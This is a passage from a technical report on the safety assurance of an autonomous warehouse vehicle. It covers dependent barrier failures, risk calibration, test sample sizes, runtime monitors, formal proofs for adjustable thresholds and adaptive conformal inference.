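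A cause that is missing from the state gets no such correction. Suppose the warehouse air is dusty 10% of the time and no sensor detects it. In clear air, the planner fails in 1% of encounters and the guard in 20%. In dust, the planner fails in 10% and the guard in 80%. On average, the planner fails in 1.9% of encounters and the guard in 26%, and multiplying these rates gives a 0.0049 probability that both fail. The true probability is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0098, about twice as high.

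The same error can occur even when the state includes dust. One equation in *ReSonAte* averages the recovery barrier over all possible states separately from the top event, which discards the connection between them whenever the state is uncertain. *ReSonAte* assumes that the environmental conditions are certain. On a real site, the designer should multiply the failure probabilities within each state before averaging across states.

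To test for dependence, engineers have to record both barriers in the same trial. The Vanderbilt procedure examines each barrier separately, so its data cannot reveal a shared cause. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the warehouse engineers could log whether the planner missed the person and whether the guard would have been too late. They would expect about 49 double failures if the barriers were independent, and about 98 in the dust example. The comparison works only if someone has thought to include dust in the simulator.

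The probability of a collision and its severity can also be linked. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that a car's tracking of other vehicles and the injury from a collision may depend on each other, which raises the overall risk. It recommends modelling such dependencies with a Bayesian network.

### Predicting what other people will do

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. In the warehouse, arrows would run from dust to the planner and the guard. If the planner fails, dust is more likely to be present, so the estimated probability that the guard fails rises from 26% to 52%.

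This approach needs a lot of data. A barrier with seven yes-or-no causes needs a table of 128 probabilities, unless the designer makes simplifying assumptions like those in the Vanderbilt rule. *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble!* (2021) used a network to estimate the probability that an automated car hits a pedestrian, given the number of pedestrians, the day and time, and the weather. Its authors knew of no published data for building an accurate network, so they designed a "simple yet reasonable" one to test the rest of their tool.

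*SINADRA* (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment; Reich and Trapp, 2020) uses Bayesian networks mainly to predict what other road users are about to do, whereas the bow-tie calculation focuses on how well the car's own barriers work. SINADRA is meant to imitate how people reason about risk with uncertain knowledge.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, released an open-source version of SINADRA. It identifies the type of situation, predicts the other road user's intention with a Bayesian network, turns that intention into a range of possible trajectories, and rates the risk. Most earlier methods predict behaviour from present position and speed, but SINADRA also uses causes that come before a change in behaviour. In a warehouse, for example, the network could use the fact that a picker's next item is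 across the aisle to predict a turn before the picker makes it.

Published results for SINADRA show more about driving than about the accuracy of its probabilities. Reich and colleagues demonstrate SINADRA in CARLA, the driving simulator that the Vanderbilt team also used, by estimating the risk that a vehicle in front brakes. *Stochastic MPC with Situation Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected SINADRA to a controller that keeps the probability of breaking a safety constraint below a chosen limit. The car drove less conservatively without additional safety violations. However, an emergency braking assistant took over whenever the car broke a constraint, so the car may have been safe even if the network's probabilities were wrong.

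### Ranking and calibration

An estimator can rank situations correctly, giving dangerous ones higher estimates than harmless ones, and still give the wrong probabilities. The first claim of the assurance case requires calibration, which means that the estimates match observed frequencies.

To measure how well the estimates rank situations by risk, engineers pair every situation that ended in contact with every situation that did not. They then calculate the proportion of pairs in which the contact situation had the higher estimate. This proportion, called the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 for random estimates and 1 for a perfect ranking. Dividing every estimate by ten does not change it, because their order stays the same.

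A risk score that only ranks moments correctly is often enough for a fixed alarm. *TRACE* (2026) describes a robot that follows a moving target and slows down when a learned collision score exceeds a threshold. The developers ranked 30,207 logged moments by score and checked how many collisions the top 1% to 20% contained. They shortlisted thresholds that would trigger in a few percent of steps and eventually chose 0.868. This procedure does not require a score of 0.868 to mean an 86.8% chance of collision. The setting was too aggressive for another tracking task, so the developers trained a separate risk model and chose new thresholds for it.

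An adjustable threshold also needs calibrated risk estimates. Raising it from 0.002 to 0.005 is supposed to mean accepting up to 5 contacts in 1,000 situations instead of 2, but that holds only if the estimates match how often contact happens.

To measure calibration, engineers group situations with similar estimates and compare the predicted number of contacts with the actual number. Among 10,000 situations with an estimate of 0.002, there should be about 20 contacts, though chance would usually produce anywhere from 12 to 29. A comparison of this size easily reveals estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten, but not those that are wrong by 20%. Engineers should repeat the comparison for each lens condition, shift and corner, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. An estimator that always gave the site's average risk would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it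 would not help the system decide when to slow down.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, made this comparison for a simulated robot that drives 36 m along a corridor while pedestrians pass and cross. Its planner estimates the probability of collision at the next step, 0.05 s ahead. The researchers deliberately made the robot's software overconfident or underconfident about the pedestrians' movements and about the robot's own position. These are the results for the most crowded corridor:

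| Confidence about pedestrians | Confidence about own position | Mean predicted risk | Observed collision rate | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Too high | 0.09% | 4.82% | 87.72% |
| Too high | Too low | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47.25% |
| Too low | Too high | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95.41% |
| Too low | Too low | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67.33% |

The predicted risk is too low in every row, by factors ranging from 2.6 to more than 100. It is also too low for every setting in the two less crowded corridors.

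Exaggerating uncertainty can make a robot less cautious, although engineers who are unsure of their inputs often do it to be safe. In the last row, where both uncertainties were exaggerated, the predicted risk halved, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, and far fewer runs succeeded than when only the uncertainty about the pedestrians' movements was exaggerated. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere in an area of 4 m², the probability that they are in the square metre ahead of the robot is 25%. If the area is 100 m², the probability falls to 1%, and the robot drives on because the person's position is so uncertain.

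When harm is rare, almost any low risk estimate gets a good Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise). The estimator in the first row scores 0.0472, where lower is better. Predicting zero risk at every step would score 0.0482, and predicting 4.82% at every step would score 0.0459, which is better than the estimator.

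The log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it heavily penalizes an estimator that gave a probability near zero to a collision that happened. Here the log loss is 1.04 for the estimator and would be 0.19 for a constant estimate of 4.82%. So for a risk estimator, the log loss and the comparison of predicted with actual counts are more useful than the Brier score.

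Comparisons between estimators have a similar limitation. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) presents an estimator for autonomous racing that runs 1,000 times a second and improves accuracy by 77% on average over several existing methods. That is a reason to prefer it, but a designer setting a threshold of 0.002 still has to measure how far its estimates are from actual collision frequencies.

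### How many situations it takes

If the true probability of contact is p, the chance of seeing no contact in n independent situations is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no contact can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.002 if a vehicle with p = 0.002 would have less than a 5% chance of the same result. This requires n to be at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − 0.002), which rounds up to 1,497 situations. A limit of 0.001 requires 2,995. The number of situations needed is approximately 3 divided by the limit.

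If one contact occurs, the test needs about 2,370 situations instead of 1,497 to support 0.002. The testers have to decide before the test whether to allow for a contact, because extending a failed test until it passes makes an unsafe vehicle more likely to pass.

Two hours of driving contain about 1,497 windows of 5 s, but in a quiet warehouse these are not all independent situations. A vehicle that is alone in an aisle for 20 minutes produces 240 nearly identical windows. The situations also have to come from the group that the claim is about, so if estimates near 0.002 occur once an hour, the test takes 1,497 hours. The test supports only the claim "at most 0.002", so an estimator whose estimates are ten times too high would pass easily.

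Checking a claim about the whole vehicle takes even longer. To support a limit of one contact per 100,000 hours, the vehicle would have to drive for about 300,000 hours without touching anyone, which is 34 years of continuous driving.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to apply such tests to the strictest limits. They propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability and that developers then show statistically that their AI system stays below it. Their example is a camera system for emergency braking, held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They use Hoeffding's inequality: in n independent trials, the chance that the observed failure rate falls below the true rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). They write that a developer can use it to calculate in advance the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence.

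Levy and Perl do not give the number of trials required. Solving e^(−2nt²) = 0.01 for n, with t = 10⁻⁹, gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials. An exact test with no failures needs about 4.6 billion.

| Limit | Confidence | Trials in an exact test with no failures | Trials under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95% | 598 | about 60,000 |
| 0.002 | 95% | 1,497 | about 374,000 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
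| 0.000000001 | 99% | about 4.6 billion | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million simulated trials per second, the exact test would take 77 minutes and the Hoeffding test 73,000 years. The Hoeffding test takes so much longer because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Its inequality must also hold for an event that happens half the time, whose results vary far more. Levy and Perl acknowledge that such bounds are "notoriously conservative", and that developers might have to retrain or abandon systems that are in fact safe enough. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the method could not certify any system.

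There are obstacles besides the sample size. Levy and Perl's tool adds disturbances such as glare, scratches and noise to images, fits a normal distribution to the network's confidence scores, and uses the tail to estimate the probability of an error. They cite tests on small networks in which the results differed from exact counts by less than 1%, but 1% is ten million times larger than one in a billion. The procedure also starts with images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses without a disturbance. It measures a probability per image, while the limit applies per hour. Levy and Perl report no measurements for the braking system, which is a proof of concept.

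Even the exact test depends on the quality of its trials. Running 4.6 billion trials is feasible only in a simulator, and someone then has to show that the simulator reproduces events that happen once in a billion trials.

### Outcomes that the slowdown hides

The calculations so far assume that someone can see how each situation would have ended. Once the risk manager is in charge, this is no longer true for the riskiest situations. Suppose the vehicle slows down in 10,000 situations with an estimate of 0.004 and touches nobody. Without the slowdown, there would have been about 40 contacts if the estimates were right and about 4 if they were ten times too high, but the log is the same either way.

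Engineers who update the estimator from such a clean log would mistakenly treat it as evidence that these situations are harmless, and the next version would no longer slow down for them. An update rule that raises the threshold after quiet hours can introduce the same error automatically. While the threshold is 0.001, the vehicle drives normally only when the estimate is below 0.001. The log therefore contains no outcomes of normal driving at estimates between 0.001 and 0.005, the range in which a higher threshold would let the vehicle drive on.

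The problem affects any system that acts on its own estimates. For example, the Vanderbilt dissertation *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* combines assessing risk at runtime with choosing a control action to reduce it, on a remote-controlled car and in the CARLA simulator.

A further estimate that includes the response can recover part of the information. The planner that Serfling and colleagues tested estimates the risk of the movement the robot is about to make, so they could compare the estimate directly with the result. For the warehouse vehicle, this comparison would show whether slowing down works, but not whether it was necessary, which a designer has to know before allowing a higher threshold.

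It would be unacceptable to test the estimates on real people by switching off the slowdown in a random sample of risky situations. If the true probability of a collision is 0.002, letting the vehicle carry on in 1,497 situations would result in about three people being hit. Dummies can replace people for simple movements, such as stepping out from behind a rack, but they can't reproduce a person noticing the vehicle and jumping back.

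Engineers can instead replay the recorded situation in a simulator without the slowdown. But people react to vehicles, and the recorded picker may have crossed because the vehicle was slowing. If the simulated vehicle keeps its speed while the picker follows the recorded path, the simulation shows a contact that a real picker would have avoided. If the simulated picker reacts, the result depends on the model of how people react. Replay also omits anyone the sensors missed, so it tends to leave out the estimator's worst errors.

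Another option is shadow operation, in which the estimator runs but cannot influence the vehicle, while a human driver or an older controller drives. The risk manager then does not affect the outcomes, but they still depend on how the driver or older controller behaves. If the older controller keeps to the worst-case limit of 1.24 m/s, a year of shadow operation provides little evidence about contacts at 2 m/s. A careful human driver also limits this evidence by slowing down at blind corners.

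*TRACE* uses controls to test a narrower question, whether the timing of the slowdowns matters. Besides the version that slows down when the risk score is high, the developers tested one that slows down at random moments and one that responds to an outdated score. If random slowdowns prevented as many collisions as those based on the current score, the score would add nothing. A warehouse operator could safely introduce random slowdowns, since an unnecessary one only delays the vehicle. The operator would learn how much slowing down helps in ordinary situations, but not what would happen if the vehicle failed to slow down in dangerous ones.

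Near misses are the most practical substitute for contacts because they happen more often. A common measure is the time to collision, which is the distance to a person divided by the closing speed. At 2 m/s and a distance of 3 m, it is 1.5 s. If there are 50 near misses for every contact, a site could record about as many near misses in a week as contacts in a year.

But engineers have to know the ratio, and it changes with the vehicle's speed. Suppose a person appears 1.5 m ahead. At 1.24 m/s the vehicle stops half a metre short of the person, and the log shows a near miss. At 2 m/s it covers 1 m before the brakes act and hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. Engineers who used a ratio measured at a threshold of 0.001, with the vehicle mostly moving slowly, would therefore underestimate the number of contacts at 0.005.

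The measure also produces false alarms and gaps. An experienced picker who walks close to a vehicle can trigger a near miss without being in much danger, and near misses with people the sensors never detect are not recorded. Engineers can reduce the gaps by counting near misses with cameras in the building instead of the vehicle's own sensors.

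## Proving that the monitor and the fallback work at every permitted threshold

Some risk estimates will be wrong however carefully engineers check them, so it matters which accidents the vehicle can avoid without them. The 5 m guard uses neither the estimate nor the threshold, so a proof that it stops the vehicle in time would hold whatever the risk manager does.

### What a monitor can decide

A runtime monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation. Neither property is enough alone, since a monitor that never raises an alarm is sound and one that always raises one is complete.

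A monitor often cannot reach a final verdict during an unfinished run. Suppose the risk estimate exceeds the threshold at noon, and the response requirement is that the vehicle must then crawl from 1.5 to 5 s after noon. One second after noon, the monitor cannot yet determine whether the vehicle will comply. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) therefore uses three verdicts: satisfied, violated and not yet known. If the vehicle is moving at 0.5 m/s two seconds after noon, the verdict is permanently "violated". A monitor can never confirm a requirement that must always hold. Even if the vehicle crawls as required this time, it could fail to do so later, so the verdict remains "not yet known".

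Some requirements cannot be checked by any monitor. For example, no log can prove that the requirement "someone eventually reviews every near miss" has been violated, because a missing review may still come, or that it has been satisfied, because a future near miss may go unreviewed. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes violations detectable. Checking whether the probability of contact is below 0.002 requires statistics rather than a monitor, because any sequence of contacts, however unlikely, is possible at that probability.

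A monitor can report a violation correctly but too late to prevent a collision. The guard requirement is that the vehicle is stationary 1.5 s after it measures a person within 5 m. If the brakes fail at 2 m/s while a person 5 m away walks towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s, the two meet 5/3.6 = 1.39 s after detection. A sound and complete monitor would report the violation 0.11 s after the collision. The designer therefore has to monitor an earlier sign, such as whether the brakes have begun to act 0.5 s after detection. The gap is then 3.2 m, which leaves 0.17 s to apply a second brake as strong as the first.

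### From the formula to the code

A monitor is a program, so it can have bugs. Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses on experimental drones and rovers, generates a monitor's C code from a short specification. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks each generated program against its specification.

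Their running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, switches the heating on below 18 °C and switches it off above 21 °C. The specification treats the temperatures as an endless sequence, while the C code keeps only five of them in memory. The tool proves three things:

1. At the start, the five stored values match the first five values of the sequence.
2. If the stored values match at an arbitrary step, they still match after the next step.
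3. At every step, the code switches the heating under exactly the conditions in the specification.

By induction, the code and the specification agree for as long as the thermostat runs. An automatic solver has to prove 5 small claims about the start and 44 about the steps, including 30 that the code never reads or writes outside its stored values. The team ran the tool on Copilot's own test examples and found several bugs in the code generator, including one that made the C code compute the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

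Copilot specifications can refer only to the past, so the warehouse engineers would have to restate the response requirement in terms of the past. If the vehicle is moving faster than 0.3 m/s now, the estimate must not have exceeded the threshold at any time from 1.5 to 5 s ago. At ten readings a second, the monitor has to store about 50 readings. Checking the limit on how fast the threshold rises requires an hour of history, or 36,000 readings, though storing only each minute's minimum would reduce that to about 60 values.

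One of the monitors that Scott and colleagues verified has adjustable thresholds. It warns when a drone is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft, which depends on how far apart they are and how soon they will be closest. Its four limits are inputs to the program. The proof, which took the solver less than a second, therefore covers any values, even ones that change in flight, although the team expects them to stay constant. But the proof shows only that the code matches the specification. If someone set all four limits to zero, the code would still match it but would hardly ever issue a warning.

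The team also applied the tool to monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence for flying the monitors was the proof and randomized tests that checked them for crashes, running time and memory use.

Scott and colleagues call their tool "sound, but not complete", meaning that whatever it proves is true but that it cannot verify some correct monitors. By default, it checks that the code applies the same operations to decimal numbers as the specification, in the same order, without calculating the results, so it does not detect rounding errors. Its proofs also depend on the correctness of the C compiler, a model of the compiled code, and the functions that the monitor calls when it raises an alarm, one of which applies the brakes in the warehouse.

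*A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) lists case studies of RTLola, another monitoring language, on unmanned research rotorcraft at the German Aerospace Center and on electric aircraft from Volocopter. *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025) presents a compiler that rewrites RTLola specifications to run faster and translates them into Rust. Any rewriting step could introduce an error, which a check on the finished program, like the one for Copilot, would catch.

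### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, the monitor can take control of the system. An unverified controller normally runs it, but a decision module switches to a simpler, verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe states. In the warehouse, the planner and the risk manager are the unverified controller, and the guard provides both the decision module and the fallback.

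The standards organisation ASTM has made this arrangement a standard practice for aircraft, F3269. A safety monitor watches functions that are too complex for conventional certification and switches to a recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find the same pattern in regulators' papers and research on aviation and spacecraft. They have a commercial interest in the pattern because they develop such systems, but their main reason for an independent monitor is convincing. A learned model's confidence in itself cannot serve as the check, because it shares the model's blind spots. If the guard braked only when the risk estimator detected danger, it would miss anyone the estimator missed.

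The switching condition is easy to get wrong. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain it with a train that must stop before a given point on the track. At each decision, the controller may accelerate only if

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ distance to the stopping point

Here v is the train's speed, A its acceleration, B its braking deceleration and T the longest time until the next decision. The first two terms give the distance the train covers in that time, and the last gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then.

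Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s with 450 m left, its acceleration A and braking B are both 0.5 m/s², and decisions come every 2 s. The train could stop in 400 m if it braked immediately, so a monitor that checks only whether the train can stop now lets it accelerate. Two seconds later the train is doing 21 m/s with 409 m left, and it needs 441 m to stop. The correct condition requires 40 + 1 + 441 = 482 m before the train may accelerate. Only 450 m are left, so it forbids the acceleration while the train can still stop in time.

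*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) reviews robot monitors that divide the possible situations into safe, warning and catastrophic states. Machin and colleagues, for example, use model checking, which searches all of a model's states, to determine whether the robot can reach a catastrophic one. They also compute the shortest series of interventions from each warning state back to safety. For the guard, the warning states begin when a person is 5 m away. At a blind corner there may be no warning state, in which case no switching condition helps.

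### One proof for every threshold

A proof can cover every permitted threshold and every sequence of changes by letting the threshold take any value in the permitted range at every step. The engineer then shows that the vehicle is safe whatever those values are. Testing the guard at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005 would cover only those three thresholds and no sequence of changes.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, use this approach for robots that drive among moving obstacles. Speeds, braking and delays appear in their proofs as symbols, so the results hold for all values. The obstacle may choose a new direction and speed at every step, up to a maximum speed. The robot's controller is also free to choose among all the manoeuvres that pass a safety check. For a vehicle already at top speed, their condition for driving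 on is

distance > v²/2b + Vv/b + ε(v + V)

where v is the vehicle's speed, b its braking, V the person's maximum speed and ε the longest reaction time. The warehouse vehicle has v = 2 m/s, b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, and the person walks towards it at V = 1.6 m/s. The condition gives 1 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 4.4 m. The vehicle covers 2.0 m of this in the 1.5 s it takes to stop, and the person covers 2.4 m. The 5 m guard therefore suffices with 0.6 m to spare.

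To turn this arithmetic into a proof, engineers need an invariant, a condition that remains true at every step. For the guard, the invariant is that the person is more than v²/4 + 0.8v metres away whenever the vehicle is moving. The gap shrinks by this distance, 2.6 m at 2 m/s, while the vehicle brakes.

1. The vehicle starts at rest, so the invariant holds.
2. If the person is more than 5 m away, the risk manager may choose any threshold and any speed up to 2 m/s. Within the 0.5 s before braking can take effect, the gap shrinks by at most 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8 m. More than 3.2 m remains, and the invariant requires 2.6 m at most.
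3. While the vehicle brakes, the gap shrinks by at most v + 1.6 metres per second. The distance that the invariant requires shrinks by exactly v + 1.6 metres per second, so the invariant still holds.
4. The required distance is positive at any speed above zero, so the vehicle never touches the person while moving.

Step 2 covers the entire risk manager, including thresholds nobody tested, every order in which the update rule might set them, and estimates that are wrong by a factor of a hundred. The 0.5 s has to include the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation, and the time the brakes take to act.

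If the reaction time grows to 0.8 s, the same condition requires 1 + 1.6 + 2.88 = 5.48 m, so the proof no longer applies to the 5 m guard at any threshold. Because the condition is symbolic, the designer can use it to find a new setting without starting again. For example, lowering the top speed to 1.8 m/s reduces the required distance to 4.97 m, which the 5 m guard exceeds by 0.03 m.

The published theorem is slightly stricter than the argument above. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure distance along two fixed axes and use the larger value. A person 5 m away on the diagonal is only 3.5 m away by that measure. To cite the theorem itself, a designer whose guard measures straight-line distance would need up to 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 m.

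The guarantee is also limited to what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety: any contact happens while the robot is stationary. A person can still walk into the stopped vehicle. "Passive friendly" safety also leaves people room to stop. If a person takes 0.5 s to react and then slows at 2 m/s², they need another 1.44 m, which brings the total to 5.84 m, more than the 5 m guard provides. A robot could be safe by never moving, so the team also proved that their robots can reach a goal and pass intersections.

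At the blind corner, step 2 fails because the person was never visible more than 5 m away. When sensor coverage is limited, Mitsch and colleagues require the robot to stay cautiously within the area it can observe. With a view of 1 m, even crawling at 0.3 m/s does not rule out contact with someone walking straight at the vehicle, because the condition requires 1.21 m. Crawling reduces the vehicle's speed at impact to about 0.25 m/s, so part of its benefit there is a less severe injury.

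### When the threshold moves during the response

Some requirements do mention the threshold, and for these it matters whether the proof treats the threshold as an unknown constant or as a value that can change at any step. For example, the software that keeps the vehicle at a crawl might store the estimates from the last 5 s and let the vehicle speed up once none of them exceeds the threshold. This is correct for any constant threshold, and an engineer could prove it for every value from 0.001 to 0.005.

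Changing the threshold during a fallback can cause a failure that testing each threshold separately would not reveal. For example, suppose the estimate reaches 0.0012 while the threshold is 0.001, and the vehicle slows to a crawl. Two seconds later, the update rule raises the threshold to 0.0014, which the specification allows. None of the stored estimates exceeds the new threshold, so the vehicle speeds up three seconds before the response requirement allows.

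A proof that lets the threshold change at every step fails at this point, and the failure shows the engineer what is wrong. The software has to store the result of comparing each estimate with the threshold in force at the time, instead of storing the estimates. With that correction, the proof works for every permitted sequence of thresholds.

A small limiter after the update rule can enforce the permitted range in the same way, by restricting any proposed threshold to what the adaptation requirement allows. Once the engineer proves that the limiter works for every possible proposal, the update rule doesn't need to be verified against these limits, even if a learned model produces the proposals.

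None of these proofs shows that 0.005 is a good threshold. They show that the vehicle responds correctly once the estimate exceeds it.

### Checking the physical model during operation

A proof about a vehicle model covers a real vehicle only if the vehicle behaves like the model. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives runtime checks for this from the proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates the method with a bouncing ball. The model simplifies the proof by assuming that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so the resulting monitor requires the ball to leave the ground as fast as it arrived. If a ball dropped from 1 m lands at 4.4 m/s and rebounds at 3.5 m/s, the first bounce is enough for the monitor to report that the model is wrong.

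ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors and can replace it with the fallback, much as in Simplex. A model monitor compares the measured motion with the physics in the proof. Both come with a proof that a run which passes the checks stays within the behaviour the safety proof covers. For the warehouse vehicle, the model monitor would check between readings that:

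- the vehicle's speed is at most 2 m/s;
- the brakes act within 0.5 s of the last reading that allowed driving;
- with the brakes fully on, the vehicle loses at least 2 m/s of speed per second until it stops;
- the distance to a person shrinks no faster than the vehicle's speed plus 1.6 m/s.

These conditions use exact real numbers, but computers round. Platzer describes another tool, VeriPhy, which turns the monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs that accounts for the rounding. Sensor readings are inexact too, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of their state. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind these tools, also helped engineers verify ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

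Measurements can also justify less caution. In an extended version of their train example, Feng and colleagues assume that the train deviates from its commands by an amount unknown beforehand. The train starts with cautious bounds on this deviation and tightens them as it measures its own acceleration. A single proof, completed in advance, covers every value of the bounds, provided that tightening a bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the overall guarantee holds only with high probability.

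Suppose the warehouse vehicle's brakes are only known to deliver at least 1.7 m/s². The guard distance must then be at least 5.2/1.7 + 1.8 = 4.86 m. Once measurements establish at least 2 m/s², the designer could reduce the distance to 4.4 m. But brakes wear, so the new bound may no longer hold later. The train example avoids this problem by treating the unknown deviation as constant. In another of the team's examples, the track's slope varies, and the train's bound on the slope loosens as the train moves away from the last measurement. A brake bound could loosen in the same way with every hour since the last brake test.

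Changes in the safety requirement itself pose a similar problem. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) notes that a conventional shield, a component that overrides unsafe actions, has to be recomputed from scratch when the requirement changes, and that the delay could be fatal. The paper's method instead prepares a shield for a whole family of requirements in advance and adapts it quickly during operation. It was tested on a robot that discovers new obstacles in unknown territory.

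### What the proof takes on trust

Such proofs move the trust from the risk manager to the sensors, the timing and the physical model. The guard's proof, for example, depends on measurements that logic cannot supply. But its assumptions are explicit, so the engineer can calculate how wrong each one may be before 5 m is too little.

| Assumption | Value in the proof | Limit if the others hold | Check during operation |
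|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.67 s | Time stamps from sensor reading to braking |
| Braking | 2 m/s² | 1.63 m/s² | Full brake test at the start of each shift |
| Vehicle speed | 2 m/s | 2.25 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Person's speed | 1.6 m/s | 2.0 m/s | Change in measured distance |
| Error in measured distance | 0 m | 0.6 m | Comparison with markers at known positions |

Values that are each within their own limits can still fail the condition together. For example, a reaction time of 0.6 s and braking of 1.8 m/s² are each acceptable alone, but together they require 5.05 m. The monitor should therefore put all the current measurements into the condition and compare the result with 5 m, instead of checking each value against its own limit.

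The reply to the objection is convincing for timing, because the vehicle can measure its reaction time on every cycle and lower its top speed when the delay grows, before anyone is close. It is weaker for braking. On a wet patch where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 7 m. The model monitor detects the reduced braking only once the vehicle is braking, when the person is already too close, and a brake test on the dry floor of the loading bay would not have revealed it. The designer therefore has to keep the vehicle off wet floors, detect them in advance, or use the lower braking value everywhere.

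People's speed is a similar case. Someone running at 3 m/s needs a guard distance of 6.5 m. A scanner with a clear view of 10 m can measure the runner's speed in time for early braking, but if a rack hides the runner until they are 5 m away, the measurement comes too late.

The table omits the hardest assumption to monitor, which is that the scanner detects the person at all. The model monitor uses the same measured distance as the guard, so it cannot detect a missed person either. A second sensor of a different kind can reveal some of these misses, unless the same dust obscures both. The rate at which both sensors miss a person has to be measured in trials with people or realistic dummies, and the proof applies only to people the vehicle detects.

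## Analysing thresholds that adjust themselves from feedback

The guard works at every permitted threshold, but at the blind corner the vehicle's safety depends on whether the update rule chooses good thresholds. Among update rules that learn from feedback, researchers have analysed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in particular depth. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The proof of its guarantee takes a few lines and makes no assumptions about how the data arise. This makes ACI attractive for a safety argument, but it is easy to read too much into the guarantee.

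### The update and its proof

Suppose the warehouse vehicle predicts once a second where a nearby picker will be one second later. The predicted point is usually somewhat off, so the vehicle draws a circle around it and stays out of the circle. The circle is a prediction set, the set of outcomes that the system treats as possible. A miss occurs when the picker turns up outside the circle.

A designer who accepts misses in 5% of predictions could choose the radius that 95% of recent errors did not exceed. This is ordinary conformal prediction, and it works as long as pickers go on behaving as before. ACI replaces the fixed 5% with an adjustable level α(t), so that the radius is the one that a share 1 − α(t) of recent errors did not exceed. After each prediction it updates the level:

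α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t))

Here α is the target of 0.05, miss(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which enlarges the circle. Each prediction without a miss raises the level by 0.0005, which shrinks the circle, so it takes 19 of them to offset one miss.

The proof has two steps:

1. The level cannot run away. Below 0, the circle covers the whole floor, so no miss is possible and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so every prediction misses and the level falls. One update changes the level by less than 0.01, so it always stays between −0.01 and 1.01.
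2. Adding up the first T updates gives α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses). Since the left side stays within narrow limits, the number of misses cannot drift far from αT.

If the level starts at 0.05, it can move by at most 0.96, so after T steps the miss rate differs from 5% by at most 0.96/(0.01T) = 96/T. This bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps, which allows any miss rate from 0 to 14.6%, and 0.96 percentage points after 10,000 steps.

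The published bound is looser than necessary for excess misses, which are what matter for safety. These misses lower the level, which can fall by only 0.06, from 0.05 to −0.01. The first T predictions can therefore include at most 0.05T + 6 misses, which is 56 in the first 1,000 and 506 in the first 10,000.

The proof holds even if the predictor is poor or the pickers react to the vehicle, but the true outcome must be available after every prediction. The vehicle can measure a picker's actual position a second after predicting it, unless the picker has gone behind a rack.

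Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of share price volatility, with a target of 10% and γ = 0.005. They show results for four of the twelve shares they examined, which they chose because a fixed level clearly failed on them. ACI's miss rate over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance would produce. The fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

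### What the average hides

Suppose the pickers spend half an hour standing at packing tables. The predictor is right every time to within the sensor's resolution, so there are no misses however small the circle gets. After 1,900 predictions, or about 32 minutes, the level has risen from 0.05 to 1 and the circle has shrunk to nothing. Then the shift ends and everyone walks off. Each miss lowers the level by only 0.0095, so the vehicle can miss about 106 times in a row before the circle covers the floor again. Its predictions are worthless for nearly two minutes. Yet the long-run bound holds throughout, because the correct predictions from the quiet half hour offset these misses and keep the overall miss rate to 106 in 2,006, or 5.3%.

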